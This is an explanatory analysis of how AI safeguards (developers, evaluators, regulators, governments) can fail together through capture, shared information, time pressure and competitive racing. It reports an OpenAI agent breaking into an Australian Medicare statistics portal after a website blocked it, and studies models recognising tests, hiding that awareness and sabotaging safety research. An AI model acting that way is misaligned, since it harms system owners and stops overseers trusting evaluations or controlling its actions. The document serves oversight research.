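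Applying the result to AI takes more guesswork. The auditors in Gujarat measured known chemicals by standard methods, so a second team could show that a reading was false. AI evaluators have no comparable method for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and two honest evaluators might disagree. Random assignment could also be harder, because an evaluator may need a long time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues raise the same problem for financial auditors and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

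AI might do better in one respect, because where there are only a few large auditors, each has more of a reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight. Their experiment gives good reason to expect that an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer will fail more often when the developer is wrong, but it gives no figure for how much more often.

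### Fukushima, and the trouble with disasters

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The operator, TEPCO, had not protected the plant against a wave that large, and the regulator, NISA, had not forced it to. NISA was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

In 2012, a commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the operator, TEPCO, had amounted to regulatory capture before the accident. Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* reports that the commission's ten members, who included a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident, held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants nine times. An estimator who had listed the operator, the regulator and the ministry as three independent safeguards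 would have been wrong about all three, and would have counted the ministry twice, because NISA was part of it.

Fukushima shows that such joint failures happen, but not how often. Parliaments set up commissions after disasters, but rarely after a regulator has quietly forced an operator to build a higher wall. In the earlier table of 1,000 scenarios, the developer failed in 200, and the evaluator also failed in 120 of these. Someone who studied only the disasters would see those 120 and miss the 80 in which the evaluator worked, and might conclude that evaluators always fail when developers do. They could draw the same conclusion if the two failed independently, even though there would then be only 40 disasters. To estimate the conditional failure probability, a researcher would also need the cases in which the operator made a mistake and someone stopped it.

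### AI companies and their auditors in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document asks companies that build advanced models for four layers of protection: internal controls on what their models can do, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives everybody's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

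Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the layers are less independent than the Swiss cheese model assumes. The accord is also voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. In the four-safeguard example, all four layers would mostly affect the developer's release decision. The auditor, like any evaluator, would count as a separate layer only if it could stop a release.

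Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Each company therefore appears free to choose its own auditor, and if it also pays that auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. The similarity is a reason to ask about back-checks and pay, but it doesn't prove that the auditors will be lenient.

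Evaluators differ in how exposed they are to capture. Irregular's customers include the developers whose models it tests, so it depends on them for income. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government, so payment is less of a worry, but it could still be lobbied or share the developers' outlook. Developers can also limit what either evaluator sees. This is a problem of information asymmetry, and it can affect even an evaluator that doesn't depend on developers for income.

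The companies may mean what they say. They know more about their models than anyone else, some of their leaders may be sincerely worried, and a rule they support could be a good one. The accord's text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It would be odd for companies to sign that if their only aim was to avoid regulation, though it commits them to very little. Carpenter and Moss would agree with part of this argument, since under their standard a benefit to the industry isn't evidence of intent.

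*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a centralised government regulator, but says that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors. It also predicts that other interests will compete for influence over an AI regulator, including teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. Their pressure could make the regulator stricter with developers, or distract it with disputes unrelated to catastrophe.

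These arguments weaken the case for capture more than the case for dependence between the developer's failures and the regulator's. Suppose a developer is completely sincere, and the regulator learns everything it knows about the model from that developer. If the developer has overlooked a danger, the regulator will probably overlook it too. The developer's sincerity is therefore a good reason to lower the estimated probability that the developer fails, but it does little to lower the probability that the regulator fails if the developer does.

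### Signs to look for

An assessor can check for capture without proving anyone's motives. Each sign below belongs in the capture column of the institutional matrix, and some also belong in other columns.

| Sign | Channel | Cells to fill |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and nobody independent repeats the tests | Payment | Evaluator |
| A few developers provide most of the evaluator's income | Payment | Evaluator; also shared suppliers if they all use the same one |
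| Officials who ruled on a developer's models soon take jobs there | Careers | Regulator, or government if they were emergency advisers |
| Developers campaigned against a power that the regulator or government now lacks | Lobbying | Regulator, government |
| An agency can't assess a model without the developer's staff | Expertise | Regulator, government; also information asymmetry |
| Officials repeat the developers' account of the risks and can't name a serious criticism of it | Shared outlook | Regulator, government |

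The cell should contain the sign itself rather than a bare "yes", so that a later reader can check it. It should also include the company's name, because several signs that trace to the same developer have a common cause, while signs that trace to unrelated companies suggest separate weaknesses.

The same cells should include evidence against capture. If an evaluator published results that embarrassed a client and the client hired it again, dependence on fees is probably doing less harm than you would expect from the contract alone. Blocking a profitable release is stronger evidence of a regulator's independence than fining companies for late paperwork.

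## Checking for information asymmetry

An evaluator that no developer pays, lobbies or hires from can still pass a dangerous model if it relies on the developer for information. Suppose the developer's safety report in the cyberattack scenario leaves out the model's ability to break into power-grid control systems. The evaluator plans its tests from the report, so it doesn't test for that ability. The regulator reads the report and sees no reason to block the release. When the attacks begin, the government's emergency staff consult the same report and start looking for a team of skilled human hackers. All three overseers fail because of the same omission, even if they are competent and honest.

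The developer may have hidden the ability or failed to notice it, and failing to notice can be worse. If the developer hides it, some employees know about it and might reveal it. If its engineers missed the ability because they tested for it badly, nobody knows about it, and the developer bases its own release decision on the same mistake.

### Three readers or three testers

Suppose three overseers each check the same 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous, and never raise a false alarm. In the first case, all three rely on the developer's report, which leaves out the danger for 20 of the 100 dangerous models. In the second, each overseer runs its own test, which misses a dangerous model with probability 0.2, independently of the other two tests.

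| | All three read the same report | Each runs its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given overseer misses a danger | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that all three miss it | 0.2 | 0.2³ = 0.008 |
| Dangerous models that all three pass | 20 | 0.8 on average |
| Dangerous share of the models that all three pass | 20 in 920, or 1 in 46 | about 1 in 1,100 |

One in ten models is dangerous. Among models that one overseer has approved, the figure is one in 46 in both versions. If the overseers share a report, the second and third are certain to agree with the first, so their approvals add no evidence and the figure stays at one in 46.

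Most real overseers fall in between, since a careful reader can notice that something is missing. If each of the three readers had an independent 50% chance of spotting the gap, the chance that all three miss the danger would fall from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Those weaknesses were visible in the material, but a fact that the developer never recorded is much harder to spot.

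A developer's own report can be more reliable than several separate tests, because the developer usually knows its model best. A report that omits a danger 1% of the time is more reliable than three independent tests that each miss it 30% of the time, since all three would miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). But an outsider can't easily tell how good the report is without some check that doesn't depend on it.

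### The Boeing 737 MAX

In one aviation case, several safeguards with real powers relied on one manufacturer's account. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

*Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* (Shepardson, 2020) reports congressional findings that Boeing withheld "crucial information" from the US regulator (the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA), airlines and pilots. The withheld information included a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) treats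 Boeing's silence about this test as concealment, but accepts that no rule required Boeing to share it.

Boeing relied on pilots as the last safeguard against an MCAS malfunction but had not told them that MCAS existed. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the lack of MCAS guidance in flight manuals and training among the factors that contributed to the first crash. An estimator would have been wrong to give the pilots a low failure probability based on how well they handle emergencies they have trained for.

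Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* explains that the FAA let Boeing employees carry out certification tasks on its behalf, which the committee called conflicted representation. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft and the regulator can't employ enough people to repeat all their work. But with each task it delegated, the FAA did less of its own testing and relied more on what Boeing employees reported.

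Foreign authorities were one step further from the evidence. Under agreements between governments, they usually accept most of the American findings on an American aircraft and examine selected points themselves. The first airline to fly the MAX was Malindo, a Malaysian carrier, according to sources cited in the House Transportation Committee's preliminary findings (2020). Several countries had approved the aircraft by the time of the crashes, but those approvals were much weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent reviews would have been.

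After the second crash, China, the European Union and many others grounded the MAX within two days, before the United States did. They had always had the power to act separately, but until the crashes they lacked information that didn't come through Boeing and the FAA.

Information asymmetry doesn't explain the whole failure. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, which is closer to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report. The case has the same limits as Fukushima, but it shows that a regulator, foreign regulators and flight crews can all depend on the same missing facts.

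### The Medicare portal

During an internal test in June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) was researching Australian medical spending. When a website blocked its access to some of the data, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. The first two dates below come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Information Age gives each a day later because it uses Australian time.

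| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal and reads public and non-public files |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
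| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the breach for the first 54 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, so OpenAI was not withholding anything. For the next 30 days, OpenAI knew and the government did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its response "was not good enough".

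The government had its own source of evidence throughout, because the agent had broken into the government's server, but it noticed nothing. That source couldn't make the government an independent safeguard if nobody checked it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government missed the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

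The documents also contain a small example of one account being repeated. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or established ongoing access. Eight days later, a briefing for the minister reported no evidence of nearly the same list of things, in nearly the same order. Services Australia was by then checking its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI described, so the briefing may have drawn on some separate evidence, but a minister who read both documents would have had trouble telling how much.

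The breach did little harm. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". A breach that disrupted a power grid would not have gone unnoticed for 84 days, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a government would learn of an attack in progress. It is better evidence about the period before a catastrophe, when the regulator and the government are deciding whether to stop a model and the warning signs are in the developer's records.

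### When the model recognises the test

Giving each overseer its own test may not prevent correlated errors, because the model itself can cause every overseer to make the same mistake. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the results mislead the developer, the evaluator and everyone who relies on either.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and agent sessions came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

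These scores measure what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

It is harder to measure whether models think about being tested when nobody asks. Li and colleagues cite the 2025 system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of runs where the model voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. More realistic tests can lower this rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested whether the model would sabotage safety research. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in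 9.8% of runs in one version of the evaluation and 2.8% in another, and the institute attributes the low rate mostly to its more realistic test environments. But when the institute asked Opus 5 to tell real records from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A low rate of stated suspicion is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant "and not always verbalized". The company's researchers examined Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. On one accounting task, the tool picked up signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the instructions nor the model's visible reasoning mentioned one.

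None of this proves that Opus 5 behaves worse in real use. It may be a better-behaved model, since it continued sabotage that was already under way in 2 of 1,482 runs, compared with 13.6% of runs for Mythos 5. The UK institute concludes that it can't be confident that good results in its tests represent behaviour in deployment. An estimator should treat that uncertainty as shared by every safeguard that uses such tests.

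In the earlier example, three overseers each run their own test, and each has a 0.2 chance of missing a dangerous model. If there is a 0.1 probability that the model recognises all three tests and behaves well in each, then for the average to stay at 0.2, each test must miss the danger about 11% of the time when the model doesn't recognise it. If the tests' misses are otherwise independent, the chance that all three miss the danger is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 0.101, nearly 13 times the 0.008 for fully independent tests. The 0.1 is invented, but it accounts for almost all of the result, so improving the tests without making them harder to recognise would barely reduce the chance that all three fail.

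### Which remedies add a source?

Overseers can reduce information asymmetry by having someone else review the developer's account or by getting facts from a source that doesn't depend on it. Both are useful, but another review of the same account does little to reveal a danger that the developer missed.

Incident reporting duties mostly let more people see what a company already knows. A duty to report within days could have removed most of the 30 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and the government didn't, but none of the 54 days before OpenAI knew. The duty's scope also matters, since Boeing broke no reporting rule by keeping the simulator result to itself. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement. A report can also lead to a separate source of evidence. After Services Australia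 received the email, its own testers confirmed the weakness and its own analysts searched the logs.

Whistleblower protection adds a source of information when managers are hiding something, because an employee who saw the original test results can contradict the official report. It can't reveal a danger that no employee has noticed, and it works only if employees dare to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, a law that protects disclosures to officials may not protect an employee who confides in a private evaluator.

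Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The threat of a fine discourages lies but doesn't correct honest mistakes. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An estimator should therefore count the EU as a separate source only to the extent that it is likely to run its own tests in time.

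Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with something like an employee's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring them in, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. Depending on their work there, they could read evidence the developer supplies or produce evidence of their own. In its earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This was much more than the public saw, but all of it came from Anthropic. By contrast, METR describes a three-week exercise in October 2026 in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, stress-tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found new vulnerabilities.

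The new arrangements allow for more testing. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

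OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could work covertly against their developers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

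Publication rights affect the dependence between institutional failures because the regulator and the government can't act on findings that never reach them. If an evaluator discovers a danger but can't tell anyone outside the company, the discovery hardly changes the regulator's conditional probability of failure.

METR could become a shared supplier, as Irregular was. It now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Google and Meta. But working across companies also lets it compare them in a way that nobody inside one of them can.

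### Why developers limit access

Some of the developers' objections to wider access are reasonable. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about evaluators publishing trade secrets or taking them to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once. The second measure would also make it less likely that one evaluator's blind spot affects several companies, although experienced evaluators are scarce.

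Security is a stronger reason to limit evaluators' access. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or hack. An estimator who lowers the probability of an unnoticed danger because evaluators have deep access may also need to raise the probability of theft. This conflict is smaller when evaluators can run any test on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model.

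Redactions are hardest to judge when the same information is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. How a company trained its model may be its most valuable knowledge and also the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. Readers of the published review can't tell whether a redaction conceals a trade secret or a risk. It helps if the evaluator has seen the redacted passage and can state whether the redaction affects its conclusions, as METR does in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

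### Questions about where the facts come from

For each safeguard on the list, an assessor should trace the facts it would act on back to whoever first observed them, and ask:

- Would this safeguard learn of the danger if the developer told it nothing? If not, its failure depends on the developer's report, however independent its staff and budget are.
- Would it learn of the danger if the developer hadn't noticed it? Reporting duties and whistleblowers can't help in that case, so the answer depends on whether somebody else tests the model or watches what it does.
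- When two safeguards agree, did they use the same document, test or contractor? If they did, their agreement counts roughly once.
- Could the model recognise the test, and did anyone measure whether it could? Several evaluators with similar tests share this weakness.
- What was the evaluator unable to see or publish, and does its report admit this? A review that doesn't mention any limits is harder to rely on than one that lists them.
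- Who receives a warning, and can that person act on it? OpenAI's email sat in a public mailbox for about a day and a half before anyone at Services Australia read it, and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

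## Checking for time pressure and competition

OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach a prime minister's office, which is fast enough for a danger that takes a year to develop but too slow for one that takes a week. Evaluators' tests and regulators' orders also take time, so a fast crisis is a common cause that can make every safeguard on the list fail.

Competition can lead one developer after another to cut testing short. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to shorten its own testing, and once it does, the rival has the same reason.

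### Four response times and two speeds

Suppose the model in the cyberattack scenario runs only on the developer's servers, so somebody can switch it off until the point of no return. After the first sign of danger, the developer usually needs nine days to switch it off, the government two weeks, the evaluator three weeks and the regulator four months. The point of no return comes a year after the first sign in a slow crisis and a week after it in a fast one.

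All four usual response times are longer than a week but shorter than a year. Because response times vary, a safeguard sometimes acts in time even in a fast crisis. It can also fail in a slow crisis for other reasons. The table gives invented figures for a case where one crisis in five is fast.

| Safeguard | Usual response time | Failure probability, slow crisis | Failure probability, fast crisis | Separate failure probability |
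|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 9 days | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Evaluator | 3 weeks | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Regulator | 4 months | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Government | 2 weeks | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.2 |

The last column is 0.8 times the slow figure plus 0.2 times the fast one. If the failures are also independent given the speed of the crisis, all four safeguards fail in about one in 290,000 slow crises and 33% of fast ones. Since a fifth of crises are fast, the chance of joint failure is about 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.066, or 41 times the 0.0016 from multiplying the separate probabilities.

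The failures are now dependent because each one is evidence about the speed of the crisis, just as each toss of the unknown coin was evidence about the coin. If the developer has failed, the chance that the crisis is fast rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the regulator's failure probability rises from 0.2 to 0.58.

Nearly all the joint failures happen in fast crises, so more accurate figures for slow crises would hardly change the result. The share of crises that are fast matters much more. If one in ten crises were fast and the two columns of crisis figures stayed the same, the chance of joint failure would halve.

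Institutions can hurry in an emergency, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Those authorities already had the power to act and knew how to keep an aircraft on the ground. A regulator will probably save less time by hurrying if it first has to establish whether it has authority over an AI model and then work out how to withdraw it.

### Drugs approved at the deadline

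Time pressure can also make a safeguard careless. Some evidence for this comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects fees from drug companies and works to review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They then looked at which drugs later had serious safety problems. (The first author is the Carpenter who wrote about regulatory capture with Moss.)

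The FDA disputed the result almost immediately. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it couldn't replicate the numbers, and deputy director Douglas Throckmorton said it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval near a deadline may reflect ordinary scheduling rather than haste.

Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes, then corrected them and added newer data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the revised figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black-box warning (a prominent label warning about a severe risk) or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The figures before the correction were 14% and 3%, so the gap narrowed in relative terms but didn't disappear. KFF Health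 News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter also said the FDA's own records contained errors.

These percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%. The result therefore depends heavily on the dates and classifications, which the two sides disputed. The FDA may also take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge, and those drugs could cause more problems later even if nobody rushed.

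*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* cites earlier findings that drugs from the FDA's faster approval routes are more often subject to safety measures after approval. One of those routes, accelerated approval, allows less complete evidence of benefit for drugs that treat serious illnesses, so the extra problems may come from thinner evidence rather than from hurried reviewers.

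The drug studies make it plausible that deadlines weaken a safeguard, but they don't justify tripling an AI regulator's failure probability because 15% is three times 5%. Those percentages are shares of approved drugs that turned out badly. A failure probability would be the share of dangerous drugs that the FDA approved, which the study doesn't report.

AI developers have reported similar pressure in their own testing. Anthropic used to require a full evaluation of its models every three months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it finished one round three days late and that the extra time improved the evaluations. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly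 shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

When several safeguards work to the same date, haste at one developer can weaken all of them instead of just one. If the developer brings a release forward by two weeks, its own testers and the outside evaluator both lose two weeks, and the regulator has less time to read their findings.

### Why racing teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

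Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n teams at the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. At the equilibrium, the gain equals the loss:

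(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding competitors lowers s because each team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness, while the advantage of skimping on safety stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

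| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everybody's | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Information does harm here because teams learn from it when they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can see that it will probably lose if it works carefully. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is low if its lead is small, because that level equals its lead over the second team divided by e (up to a maximum of 1).

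Some of these results reverse under other assumptions. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, disaster is less likely when all capabilities are public (67%) than when each team knows only its own (78%). Adding teams can also lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

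The information in the model is about capability, so the result is not a reason for developers to hide their precautions from each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and note that agreements could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow developers down, that only the winner's safety matters, and that the race happens once. Real developers release one AI system after another, and customers may avoid a company whose AI breaks into other people's systems. The model also has no regulator. Its results give a reason to expect competition to lower safety, but its percentages shouldn't go into an estimate.

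### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's older policy required certain protections to be in place before its models reached certain levels of capability. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes that commitment conditional.

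If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors are close but all of them can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary. It makes no promise to delay if competitors are close and at least one of them can't make a strong safety argument.

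Anthropic argues that the risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable if a pause wouldn't slow the others down, but an outsider can't easily check that. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to be sure.

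Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, still contains the clause. By then the policy also included a statement that the company would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that no incident prompted the decision, and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Anthropic made these changes less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

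The six-week delay is evidence that Anthropic would sometimes slow down in a close race, which an estimator who read only the clause might have ruled out. But the delay was short, and Anthropic may not be willing to repeat it if a rival pulls ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the delay, Amodei argues that the risks depend on how developers and governments act, including whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back. The legislation he proposes would let regulators block releases and some internal uses. A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the reason for a conditional promise.

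Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning appears to be that strict rules at one company achieve less once a similar danger is available elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it.

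OpenAI may not keep the clause. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was rewriting the framework by 18 August. Anthropic's policy may also change again, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a separate policy on the pace of development. An estimator should look up the current text of both policies and note its date.

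Together, the clauses allow one careless company to loosen two other companies' commitments. If a third developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, and if the race is close, Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions no longer applies. Neither company has to lower its standards, but both become more likely to.

The effect on joint failure depends on the scenario. If any one dangerous model could cause the catastrophe, the third developer's lapse is enough to get past the first safeguard. Lapses at the other two matter because the remaining safeguards then have three models to stop instead of one. A regulator that misses each dangerous model with probability 0.2 misses at least one of three with probability 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49 if its misses are independent. If it always misses either all three or none, the probability stays at 0.2.

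### How fast institutions and AI move

Passing a law usually takes much longer than changing a company's policy. Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that provide or use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, will have extra duties. The first of these were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which delays the first group by 16 months.

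One measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

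| Doubling time | Growth in task length over a 16-month delay |
|---|---|
| 196 days | about 6 times |
| 4.2 months | about 14 times |
| 89 days | about 44 times |

The range is wide because small differences in doubling time compound, and nobody knows which rate will continue. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

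The delay shows that a law can take effect more than a year late, so an estimator who counts on a future law should allow for some chance that it won't be in force when the crisis comes. The delay doesn't remove a safeguard from the cyberattack scenario, because the postponed duties don't govern the release of frontier models.

### Recording time pressure

For each safeguard, the assessor should split the response time into the time needed to notice the danger, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. This table breaks down the invented response times from the earlier example.

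| Safeguard | Notice | Decide | Take effect | Total | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
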